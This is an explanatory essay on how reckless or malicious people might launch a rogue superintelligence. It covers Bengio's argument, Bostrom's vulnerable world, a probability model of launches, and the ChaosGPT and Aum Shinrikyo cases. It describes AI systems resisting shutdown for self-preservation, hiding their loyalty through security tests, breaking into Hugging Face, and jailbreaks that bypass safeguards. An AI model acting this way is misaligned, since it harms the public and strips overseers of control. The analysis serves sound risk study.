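# Reckless or Malicious Actors and the Launch of a Rogue Superintelligence

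## What the scenario is and where the idea came from

A superintelligence is an AI system that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one as of December 2026, though several companies are working towards it. Much AI safety research is about how the makers of such a system could keep it under control, or give it goals that are good for people. Even if this research succeeds and careful developers learn to build a safe superintelligence, someone reckless, or someone who wants destruction, might still launch an unsafe one.

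A safe AI design protects people only if developers use it, so even after the technical problem is solved, a reckless or malicious actor could still launch a rogue superintelligence. In 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general worry that some technology may one day let a few people wreck civilization, which he called the vulnerable world hypothesis. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI systems, set out a step-by-step version for AI in his May 2023 blog post *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. The post is still a good place to see which assumptions the worry depends on.

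### Launching, releasing and going rogue

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power, or compute, can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

Releasing a model means letting others use it, by publishing its weights or selling access. Launching a system means starting it with the freedom to act in the world, for example with a goal, an internet connection and nobody approving each step. A company that publishes weights does not launch a system by doing so, but anyone who downloads them could launch one built on them, and the company's own caution would then make very little difference.

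A rogue AI is an AI system that acts on its own in catastrophically harmful ways and that people cannot reliably stop. Others, such as the security company Trend Micro, use the term more loosely for systems that act against the interests of their creators, their users or humanity in general, which includes a lot of minor misbehaviour. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom recounts how commentators argued in 2026 over whether OpenAI's models had gone "rogue" when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the stricter definition they had not, since no catastrophe followed.

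Alignment means making an AI system pursue the right goals. Often that means the goals its makers or users intend, and sometimes it means goals that are good for people. For most users the difference is small. But if a user wants everybody dead, a system perfectly aligned with that user is about the worst system anyone could launch.

### Three neighbouring dangers

A careful laboratory might lose control of a superintelligence despite its precautions. Better alignment methods would help that laboratory, because it would use them, but they would not stop a developer who skips them to save time or someone who wants to cause harm. Carefulness is a matter of degree, though, and observers disagree about how careful a given company has been. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport discussed companies that had given hacking tools to agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by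 themselves) and left them running unwatched for days. He called this "spectacularly negligent". If he is right, some events that look like careful developers losing control should be classed as reckless launches.

Someone who uses AI as a tool, for instance to design a pathogen, chooses each step, and the police can end the project by arresting that person. A rogue superintelligence would carry on without the person who launched it. News coverage tends to treat misuse and loss of control separately. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, describes one path in which humans weaponize powerful AI and another in which they lose control of it. A malicious launch combines the two, because a person deliberately starts a system that they can no longer call back, and may not want to.

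In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) doubts that the distinction deserves so much attention. He thinks the fundamental danger is that superintelligence would confer great power and make dangerous technologies easier to build, whether or not any system escapes control. He also thinks many people who found rogue systems implausible have mistakenly dismissed the whole risk. His point is especially relevant to malicious actors, because an obedient superintelligence in the hands of a mass murderer might do as much damage as a disobedient one, and a safeguard that only detects disobedience would miss it.

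The last related scenario is a seizure of power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a very small group, or even one person, could take over a country with AI systems that obey them. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. AI workers could replace those people and be loyal to one leader, or could pass every security test while hiding their true loyalty. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. They want to rule afterwards, so they need their AI to stay under control.

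Measures to prevent a coup can conflict with measures to prevent a reckless launch. Coup plotters benefit from exclusive access to the strongest systems, so Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing those systems with multiple stakeholders. But each additional holder could launch something carelessly or have a copy stolen. The extent of the conflict depends on how widely the systems are shared, and giving them to a few vetted institutions is far more limited than offering a public download. Both dangers could also occur in a single event, if a plotter launches a system that turns out to be less loyal than it seemed. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a follow-up to his 2023 post, counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as a catastrophic harm, so his subject includes some coups.

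### Bengio's argument, step by step

Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could act in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". Because of the word "could", a system can meet this definition even if it never hurts anyone.

He then proposes two hypotheses. The first is that machines can reach human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines. Anyone who rejects this, he says, must either believe in some supernatural ingredient or deny that intelligence consists of computations that could run on other hardware. The second is that a computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass humans, because it would have advantages that brains lack. It could copy itself onto many machines and pool what all the copies learn. It could also read the whole internet, while a brain takes in information slowly. Bengio grants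 that evolution gave brains useful built-in tendencies for learning that AI systems still lack. But evolution was limited to about 12 watts per brain, while the 10,000-chip clusters that trained the best models of 2023 used roughly a million watts.

Three claims follow.

**Someone could build an autonomous, goal-directed superintelligence.** Engineers already use reinforcement learning, which rewards systems for success, to train them to pursue goals. If the two hypotheses hold, the same method could work on a superintelligent system. Bengio calls a system autonomous if it sets its own goals, possibly as steps towards goals that people gave it. He expects people to state their goals in ordinary language, so almost anyone could give the system a malicious one.

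**Such a system is potentially rogue unless its goals strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.** Bengio gives the example of an AI that is told to fix climate change and designs a virus that decimates the human population, because humans are the main obstacle and the instructions did not clearly define harm. He accepts that harm is not certain and that engineers may learn to align such systems well enough. But he says that nobody has yet worked out how, and that a system much more powerful than people could amplify even a slight misalignment.

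**Someone could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as the principles for building superintelligence are known.** Given the earlier steps, the only other requirement is a failure of alignment, and over two decades of research suggest that alignment is easy to get wrong. One objection is that even if someone could build such an AI, it doesn't follow that anyone will. He concedes this point too, and the argument then turns from machines to people.

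Bengio writes that the fastest route to a rogue AI is for a person with the skills and means to build one on purpose, in order to destroy humanity or part of it. Hatred, psychosis and cults already drive some people to mass violence. The damage has been limited because such people are somewhat rare and individuals generally lack the means to cause a catastrophe on the scale of humanity. A public recipe for a rogue AI would give them the means. Bengio contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which take huge capital and expertise and destroy one city or region per bomb. He concludes that if a recipe exists and is generally accessible, one or a few "genocidal humans" are enough.

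Bengio doubted, from what he had seen, that developers could build in safeguards that such a person could not remove. OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to avoid bad behaviour, but within a few months users had found prompts that bypassed its restrictions.

The three claims don't assume cheap hardware or public code, so they would hold even if only two governments could afford a superintelligence. The conclusion about one or a few people does require the recipe to be public and the hardware to be within an individual's reach. Bengio reaches it by extrapolating that if computing keeps getting cheaper and open-source developers keep playing a leading role, any hacker will be able to put their own instructions on top of a model someone else trained. Training a model from scratch was far beyond an individual's reach in 2023, as his own figure of a million watts shows. Running or altering a finished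 model takes much less power, and his argument relies on this route. If hardware stays expensive and developers keep their code and weights secret, the danger remains, but it comes from companies and states instead of lone individuals.

Bengio adds that a rogue AI could also emerge without anyone wanting one, if armed forces preparing for cyberwar or companies fighting for market share give their systems more autonomy to make them stronger. He would prefer that people build AI with no agency. His later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, develops this into a proposal for "Scientist AIs", which would advance human knowledge and monitor misaligned agents. His 2023 post already contains a difficulty for any such plan. The language models of the time had little agency, but a program called Auto-GPT showed how to turn them into goal-driven systems.

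In a LessWrong discussion of *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, one reader picked out Bengio's remark that knowing how to build safe superintelligence would not prevent others from building rogue ones, and said that people rarely discuss this as a source of extinction risk. The reader thought a real superintelligence on humanity's side would deal with the problem. On that view, the danger lies in the period when well-behaved AI systems exist but are too weak or too disorganized to police the world, and somebody else's system starts improving itself rapidly. That period might last a while, because improving a system while preserving complicated human values at each round is harder than improving one whose values can be anything. Another reader saw a political obstacle: if people regard any AI that shuts down open-source development as misaligned, a well-meaning superintelligence could not take that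 step even where safety required it.

### How close superintelligence is

AI in late 2026 can do some of the hardest intellectual work. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Computer checks confirmed all 17 million lines within a day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). AI also speeds up AI research, though unevenly. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to,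 and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to this judgement (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Largely because of METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April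 and May expects much slower progress, even towards AI less capable than superintelligence. The median expert expects AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation in 2050, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record) in 2047, assuming it comes this century (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The panel has underestimated AI progress before. In 2025, its median expert gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

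### Where people disagree

The scenario needs three things to be true, and informed people dispute each of them.

The least disputed premise is that someone can build a superintelligence at all. Few researchers reject Bengio's hypothesis that brains are machines. Still, success with proofs that a computer can check line by line, a favourable case for AI, does not establish that a system will far surpass people at nearly everything, including work where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right. The disagreement is mostly about when superintelligence could be built, which matters here because it determines how long anyone has to put safeguards in place.

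It is much more doubtful whether a small actor could have a superintelligence. Today's strongest systems come from a few very rich companies. A small group would have to find a far cheaper way to build its own, or get hold of what others had built. Axios calls free open-weight models "a potential runway for bad actors". Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trained an AI that replaces human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe, and maybe the weights too. A cult or a lone programmer may not be able to pull off a theft that a major state could, although the recipe would be easier to leak again once it had leaked the first time.

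People disagree most about the premise that nobody could stop the system. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a blog post that deliberately leaves out hedges, argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence and that detection matters more than prevention. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that somebody's copy of a superintelligent AI is basically guaranteed to go rogue, whether on orders, through a misunderstanding or because it "snaps", unless the world changes course or something else kills us first. According to the post, whether one such system would be fatal depends on what opposes it. It could hide and wait if it faced only humans. The result is much less clear if it faced other AI systems of similar strength, and people might have to hand those systems a great deal of power to have any chance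 of winning.

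## How the danger grows with the number of people able to launch such a system

If one rogue superintelligence could be fatal, everyone's safety depends on the most careless or hostile of the people able to launch one. Each person added to that group could be more dangerous than anyone already in it. Writers on nuclear and biological weapons worked out most of this reasoning before anyone applied it to AI.

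### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and nobody can uninvent a technology.

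Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, so only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could ban nuclear physics, but the expelled students would speculate about the reason and some would guess it. It could also confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. Eventually nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

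The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

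- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that over 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

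Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. In his view, only far stronger policing and global governance would give general protection.

"Easy nukes" is an example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would choose to destroy civilization, makes devastation extremely likely. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors such as states have incentives to cause devastation, for instance because whoever strikes first with nuclear weapons survives. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming. In a Type-0 vulnerability, people use a technology in good faith and it unexpectedly causes devastation, as would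 happen if a physics experiment destroyed the planet.

Superintelligence could fit more than one type. If small groups could afford to build it, it would be Type-1. Bostrom himself uses a race to build it as an example of Type-2a, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who takes greater risks. If all the developers wrongly agreed that a system was safe, that would be Type-0.

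A Type-1 technology doesn't have to be very easy to use if a single use does enough damage. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb. But if the same five people could spend the year making a germ that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilization to end within a few years, because only one group has to succeed. A rogue superintelligence that nobody could stop would be similar, because only one group would have to launch it.

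### The law of mad science

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, expressed a similar worry in a half-joking version of Moore's law, which describes the steady rise in the number of transistors on a chip. His version, as quoted in Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, is that the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

A forum post, *open problems in the law of mad science*, points out that the law goes further than Bostrom's hypothesis. Bostrom asks what would happen if nuclear weapons were cheap and easy to make, while the law implies that weapons like that are coming. The post treats the law as serious but vague, since nobody has explained what determines the size or speed of the drop.

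IQ is probably the wrong measure. When Schneier on Security (2015), a security blog, quoted the law, one reader replied that an ordinary person could probably learn from the internet how to build a nuclear bomb but would still lack the plutonium. Another suggested that experts could package and sell each difficult step, as they do with malicious software, so that the buyer would need money and contacts more than intelligence.

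In his 2006 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky suggests asking how much AI's builders must understand, rather than how much hardware they need, and argues that they need to understand less as hardware improves. Natural selection, the extreme case, produced human intelligence with no understanding, through an enormous amount of trial and error. Better hardware therefore helps people build AI by brute force, but he sees no clear reason why it would help them make that AI friendly. He also guessed that the first builders would need a tremendous effort to succeed.

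### Sotos's model

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2018) calculated how long a civilization would last once many of its members could end it, partly to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. He was writing about biotechnology, but the mathematics applies to any technology that can end a civilization.

E is the number of actors (people, groups or states) able to end civilization, and P is each actor's chance of doing so in a given year. For superintelligence, E is the number of actors able to launch one, and P is each actor's yearly chance of launching a rogue one.

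Each actor gets through a year without a launch with probability 1 − P. If the actors are independent, the chance that all E of them do so is (1 − P)^E. Over y years, the chance of survival is

(1 − P)^(Ey)

To find the median survival time, set this equal to one half and solve for y:

y = ln(0.5) / (E × ln(1 − P))

When P is small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P. (For P = 0.001 it is −0.0010005.) Since ln(0.5) is about −0.7, the median survival time is about

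0.7 / (EP)

The risk therefore depends only on the product EP, which is roughly the expected number of launches per year. Doubling the number of actors raises the risk exactly as much as doubling the chance that each one launches such a system. The risk becomes serious long before the median time, reaching 1% in about a seventieth of that time and 5% in about a thirteenth.

To gauge E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers on "genetic techniques" from 2008 to 2015. He found about 585,000 papers with some 1.56 million author names, of which roughly 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. These people might be able to exploit a civilization-ending genetic technique if somebody discovered one, which is far from certain. Sotos also notes that far fewer people engineer organisms. He put E in 2018 at only about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia.

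But he thought that a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000. The risk would then reach 1% in about ten years even if P were one in ten million. If a million hospital staff routinely engineered viruses to treat cancer, P would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk below 1% for a decade, which he called "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature". He predicted that human civilization's median survival time would be decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about P.

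P covers mistakes as well as malice. Sotos's list of reasons includes hate and lust for power, but also stupidity, gullibility, ineptitude and designs that are not fail-safe. For AI, the non-malicious reasons could easily matter more. As Yudkowsky says, hardly anyone would knowingly press a button that set off a global catastrophe, but people might press it if they were confident that it did something else. A developer who wrongly believes that a superintelligence is safe adds to P just as a terrorist does, and a background check would not catch the developer. Sotos would also count machines in E if they had the means to end civilization, so AI agents able to build and start a superintelligence would count too, and there could be a great many of them.

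Nobody has measured P, and history provides very little evidence about it. Two leaders held huge nuclear arsenals for sixty years, which makes 120 actor-years without a catastrophe. If P had been 1 in 200 per actor per year, the chance of such a run would still have been about 55%, so we can't use the record to tell that value from one in a billion. Experts also disagree. Bostrom cites one estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, along with scholars who think the risk was always very low.

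### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 actors could launch a superintelligence, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of launching a rogue one. Both numbers are made up for illustration. The expected number of rogue launches is then 0.1 per year, or about one a decade. The median survival time is about 7 years, and the chance of surviving a century is about 1 in 22,000.

For a 99% chance of surviving the century, EP would have to be about 0.0001, a thousand times lower. To lower it that much, safeguards would have to stop about 99.9% of launches.

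| Launches that safeguards stop | EP per year | Median survival | Chance of surviving a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 7 years | 0.005% |
| 90% | 0.01 | 69 years | 37% |
| 99% | 0.001 | 690 years | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.0001 | 6,900 years | 99% |

Safeguards that stop 99% of launches still leave almost a one in ten chance of catastrophe within the century. The result is the same whether the safeguards reduce the number of capable actors, make each actor less likely to try, or catch people in the attempt. Three weaker safeguards that each stop 90% of launches would together stop 99.9% if their failures were independent. But the failures may well be correlated, since someone clever enough to get past one safeguard is more likely than most to get past the other two.

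So far every actor has had the same P. If P differs between actors, the yearly chance of survival is the product of every actor's (1 − P). A single actor with P = 1 makes that product zero, even if the other 999 would never launch anything. Sotos has in mind somebody who learns the necessary skills in order to end civilization. Making everyone else more careful doesn't protect against this person, so somebody has to take away their means or stop them in the act.

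Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" of people who would destroy a city and whom no punishment would deter. Fewer might be willing to destroy everything. If the figure is one in a million and capable actors are a random sample of humanity, a group of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including at least one such person. The chance rises to about 16% for a group as large as Sotos's 180,000 prolific authors, and to 63% for a million people. Real experts are not a random sample, because employers screen out some dangerous people and anyone set on destruction has a special reason to join the field.

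### Testing the assumptions

Real actors influence each other, although Sotos assumes that they are independent. Competing developers might all cut corners at once. A spectacular attack might inspire imitators, while a near miss might make everyone more careful. Even well-meaning actors are dangerous in large numbers, because the one who most underestimates the risk can launch a system even if all the others hold back. This is known as the unilateralist's curse.

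Uncertainty about P makes a larger difference. Suppose P is the same for every actor and is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 million. With 1,000 actors, the chance of surviving a century is about 50%, because humanity almost certainly survives if the low figure is right and almost certainly doesn't if the high one is. Putting the average P into the formula gives less than 1%. Sotos writes that spreading P around an average lowers the chance of survival. That is right if some actors are more dangerous than others, but uncertainty about how dangerous they all are raises the chance.

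The same sort of uncertainty limits how much partial measures help. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people willing to destroy civilization, would cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5% or 10%. Depending on the technology, it might take one such person to devastate civilization, or thousands. Halving the group helps only if the number needed for a catastrophe falls between its new size and its old size, which is a narrow range when the number needed could vary by several powers of ten.

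Holding E constant is also unrealistic. No one can launch a superintelligence today, so E is zero, and the first actors able to do so would probably be a few companies. With five actors and P at 1 in 10,000, the median survival time is nearly 1,400 years. But if E grows at a continuous rate r, Sotos shows that a survival time of y years shrinks to ln(1 + ry)/r. If the number of actors doubled every year, 1,400 years would become about ten, by which time there would be roughly 5,000 actors. The doubling could not continue forever, but it would only have to last about a decade. P might fall during those years as developers learn to build safer systems, but only among actors who use what they learn.

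Sotos also assumes that the first attempt always succeeds. If only one rogue launch in ten led to catastrophe, the median in the worked example would rise from 7 years to about 70, and the failures would serve as warnings. Yudkowsky considered a world in which one unfriendly AI could kill everybody despite the efforts of friendly ones, and no AI was powerful enough to stop people from building more. He compared it to drawing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs comes up. Only unanimous restraint would work in that world, and he thought nobody could achieve it. But he thought such a world unlikely, because he expected the first sufficiently powerful AI either to wipe people out or to protect them from the rest.

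The 99.9% requirement is so strict largely because the danger is assumed to last a century. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities that open and then close when people can afford adequate protection. If the danger lasted only five years, a 99% chance of getting through that period would require an EP of about 0.002, and safeguards in the worked example would have to stop 98% of launches.

Sotos gives several reasons why defenders might not close the window so soon. After they counter one form of attack, someone may find another. They have to invent a defence and distribute it, and leaders have to decide in time to use it. Some attacks may have no defence. He was thinking of epidemics, where a vaccine may have to reach billions of people, but software defences could spread much faster. With superintelligence, the wait for well-behaved AI systems that can contain any new one could last months, decades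 or for ever.

### Is destruction getting easier?

If the number of capable actors never rises above a handful, most of the larger figures above don't apply. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 reply on Overcoming Bias to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that small groups can do more and more damage. He had yet to see a data series showing this trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes, though people often claim it for them. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people than they could have 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. Lethality rose sharply until the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed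 large support teams.

This is a good objection to the law of mad science, which is a claim about a trend, but it is weaker against Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only one black ball. In the "easy nukes" story, a graph of the damage one person could do would have looked reassuring right up to Szilard's discovery. Sandberg's point about support teams is also less reassuring for AI, because a system that can do the work of specialists could be its own support team. One of Hanson's readers remarked that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build. This applies even more to an AI model's weights, which a thief can copy while the owner keeps the original, although the thief would still need computers to run them.

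Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law", because it is very hard to weigh an unlikely catastrophe that stronger government would prevent against one that it would cause. Bostrom accepts that there are dangers on both sides, since universal surveillance could help despots crush rebellions, and a world government might fall to a pernicious ideology and never allow an alternative. Stopping 99.9% of launches could take very intrusive powers if a million programmers were able to launch a rogue superintelligence, but if only five companies were able to, inspectors could watch them and leave everybody else alone.

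## People who would launch one on purpose

Someone might launch a superintelligence knowing that it could end civilization, or even because it could. A person who wants to kill everyone can give up control of the system at launch, but one who wants to collect a ransom or to rule has to keep control, so their AI would go rogue only if the plan went wrong.

### What they might want

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists eleven kinds of people and organizations that might build a malevolent AI. Most of them would need to stay in charge to get what they want. Armies and governments want dominance, companies want a monopoly, and criminals want a system that takes risks for them. Only doomsday cults and people seeking "suicide by AI" want death itself. Psychopaths are included because they might do anything to get into the history books. The list also includes people who deny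 that AI is risky and drop all precautions to prove it, and unethical safety researchers who build something dangerous to justify their funding. These last two groups would be launching a dangerous system on purpose without wanting a catastrophe. The list is a set of guesses, with no evidence about how many people of each kind exist.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, by who intends the killing: nobody, a state, an institution, a few individuals or the AI itself. A case that fits several categories goes into the first that fits. An attack aimed at some people that kills nearly everyone counts as intentional. This follows a rule from homicide law, under which someone who means to murder one person and kills a crowd has murdered the crowd.

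Extortion could lead to the launch of a rogue superintelligence. In one story, a robotics company in conflict with governments releases lethal germs everywhere and offers its private vaccine as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails and most people die. An extortionist might only threaten to launch a superintelligence, but the threat is most convincing if the system is ready to run, and then a mistake or a panicking accomplice could start it.

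The story about individuals begins with companies selling realistic simulations of the world. Some customers commit atrocities in them for fun and compete on leaderboards for the most shocking. Jokes about exterminating humanity become common, which gives cover to people who mean it. Some of these people want justice for past genocides or for harm to the environment. Others want to give AI a fresh start without humanity's flaws, to end human suffering by ending human life, or to feel the power of killing everyone. Several groups and their AI systems rehearse a worldwide attack in the simulations until they have fixed every step that might fail, and then they carry it out.

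Critch and Tsimerman offer no evidence that simulated violence leads to real violence. The simulated rehearsals are more worrying, because a plan with many steps usually fails at one of them, and nobody has ever been able to practise killing everyone. But the simulation would have to predict how police and armies react, and defenders could rehearse too. The AI in this story helps its owners, so it is closer to a weapon than to a rogue, but the same motives could lead to a rogue launch. One such motive is a sort of compassion. A person who sees extinction as a mercy might be gentle and patient, so a test for violent traits could easily miss them.

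The launcher wouldn't have to tell the system to kill anyone. The UK government's 2023 *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* describes a bad actor who gives an AI the goal of preserving itself. Anyone able to switch the system off would then be an obstacle to that goal. The paper mentions terrorists who want to harm society or raise their profile, and people who believe that AI systems are humanity's natural successors. It also calls catastrophic loss of control "hypothetical and hotly disputed". Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control*, an article about the paper, called the scenario highly unlikely with the technology of the time. It cited the linguist Emily Bender among experts who think such warnings are irresponsible because they divert attention from real harms. Their objection is about priorities, and it could have been right in 2023 even if stronger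 systems later make the danger real.

### People who want AI to succeed us

Some people might launch an uncontrolled superintelligence because they think it deserves to be free. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK Parliament's upper house, mentions that people might make an AI hard to control in order to protect it from interference. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) expect that people will form emotional bonds with chatbots and that some will demand rights or autonomy for them.

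A more ambitious view is that AI should eventually take humanity's place. Hendrycks and colleagues cite three prominent people who have expressed similar views. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly regards AI systems as humanity's rightful heirs and has called it "speciesist" for humans to keep control of them. The AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber said that "humans will not remain the crown of creation", but thought this was okay because there is beauty and grandeur in being a tiny part of a universe moving towards higher complexity. Richard Sutton, another leading AI scientist, asked "why shouldn't those who are the smartest become powerful?" He accepts that AI systems "could displace us from existence" and says that "we should not resist succession".

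No one calls for killing people in these statements. Schmidhuber makes a forecast and finds some consolation in it. Sutton advises people not to fight something he considers inevitable. A succession could in principle be peaceful, if people handed over power willingly or had fewer children. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about "accelerationism", the wish to develop AI as fast as possible without restrictions. But a person can want fast progress because they expect humans to benefit from it, so being an accelerationist is weak evidence that someone would give up control.

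The view could still lead to a rogue launch. Someone who thinks it is wrong to control a superintelligence has a reason to launch one without controls, and may accept a risk of extinction on behalf of billions of people who would refuse it. Sutton's reasoning also has a gap, because an AI could be far better than people at governing and still have no right to remove them. Some people who hold this view are eminent researchers or founders of technology companies, with far more skill and money than most doomsday cults. Holding the view is very different from acting on it, though, and Hendrycks and colleagues give no example of anyone who launched a system for this reason.

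### Two attempts

At least one person has told an AI agent to destroy humanity. In April 2023, a user of Auto-GPT, a program that turned language models into agents, set up a version called ChaosGPT. According to The Quint, an Indian news site, the user gave it five goals: wipe out humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos, control people through manipulation and become immortal. The user turned on "continuous mode" despite a warning that the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

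ChaosGPT searched for the most destructive weapon available and settled on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, it also tried to recruit other AI agents to help with its research and tweeted to influence people. When Vice reported on it, its only effect had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* said that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons. Similar agents struggled with long-term planning and repeated their own mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues add that ChaosGPT could not hack computers, or survive and spread. They imply that it ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reported that it used the older GPT-3.5, which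 makes its failure even less surprising. At least one of these 2023 limits no longer holds, since OpenAI's models have now broken into Hugging Face.

The user's motive is unclear. A video of the run appeared on YouTube, and The Decoder called the experiment macabre or entertaining, depending on one's point of view. Curiosity or a wish for attention seems more likely than a wish for extinction. If the model had been a superintelligence instead of GPT-3.5, the motive might not have affected the outcome.

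The leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo were serious about causing the apocalypse. As Nielsen recounts, the cult began in 1987 and had over 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Many were educated people in their twenties and thirties, and some had significant expertise in science and technology. The cult predicted that a nuclear conflict between the United States and Japan would start the apocalypse in 1997, and that its own members would be saved. After it failed to win political power in 1990, its leaders tried to cause the apocalypse themselves. Most members didn't know that the cult had programmes for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, or that it had bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium.

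On 20 March 1995, five members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult left bags of liquid sarin, a nerve agent, on trains in the Tokyo subway. The sarin evaporated, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult killed dozens of people across all its attacks, but the historian Charles Townshend, whom Nielsen quotes, writes that police raids found enough sarin to kill over four million. Killing that many would presumably require wasting none of it, but the gap between that number and the actual death toll is still enormous. The cult was much better at making weapons than at using them, and leaving bags of liquid to evaporate on a train is a crude way to spread a gas.

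Most of Aum Shinrikyo's intended victims survived because the cult dispersed its sarin poorly, and the police stopped the cult only after it had attacked. Neither the attackers' incompetence nor a police raid would be much protection against the launch of a superintelligence, because the system could plan the attack itself and a raid on the people who launched it might come too late.

### How many such people there are

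Nobody has a good estimate of how many people would launch a rogue superintelligence on purpose. Nielsen writes that many individuals and groups have tried to bring about an apocalypse, and that they were often seriously mentally ill and usually not very competent. Critch and Tsimerman mention the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which openly favours human extinction. It wants people to choose extinction, so its existence is not evidence that anyone wants to kill.

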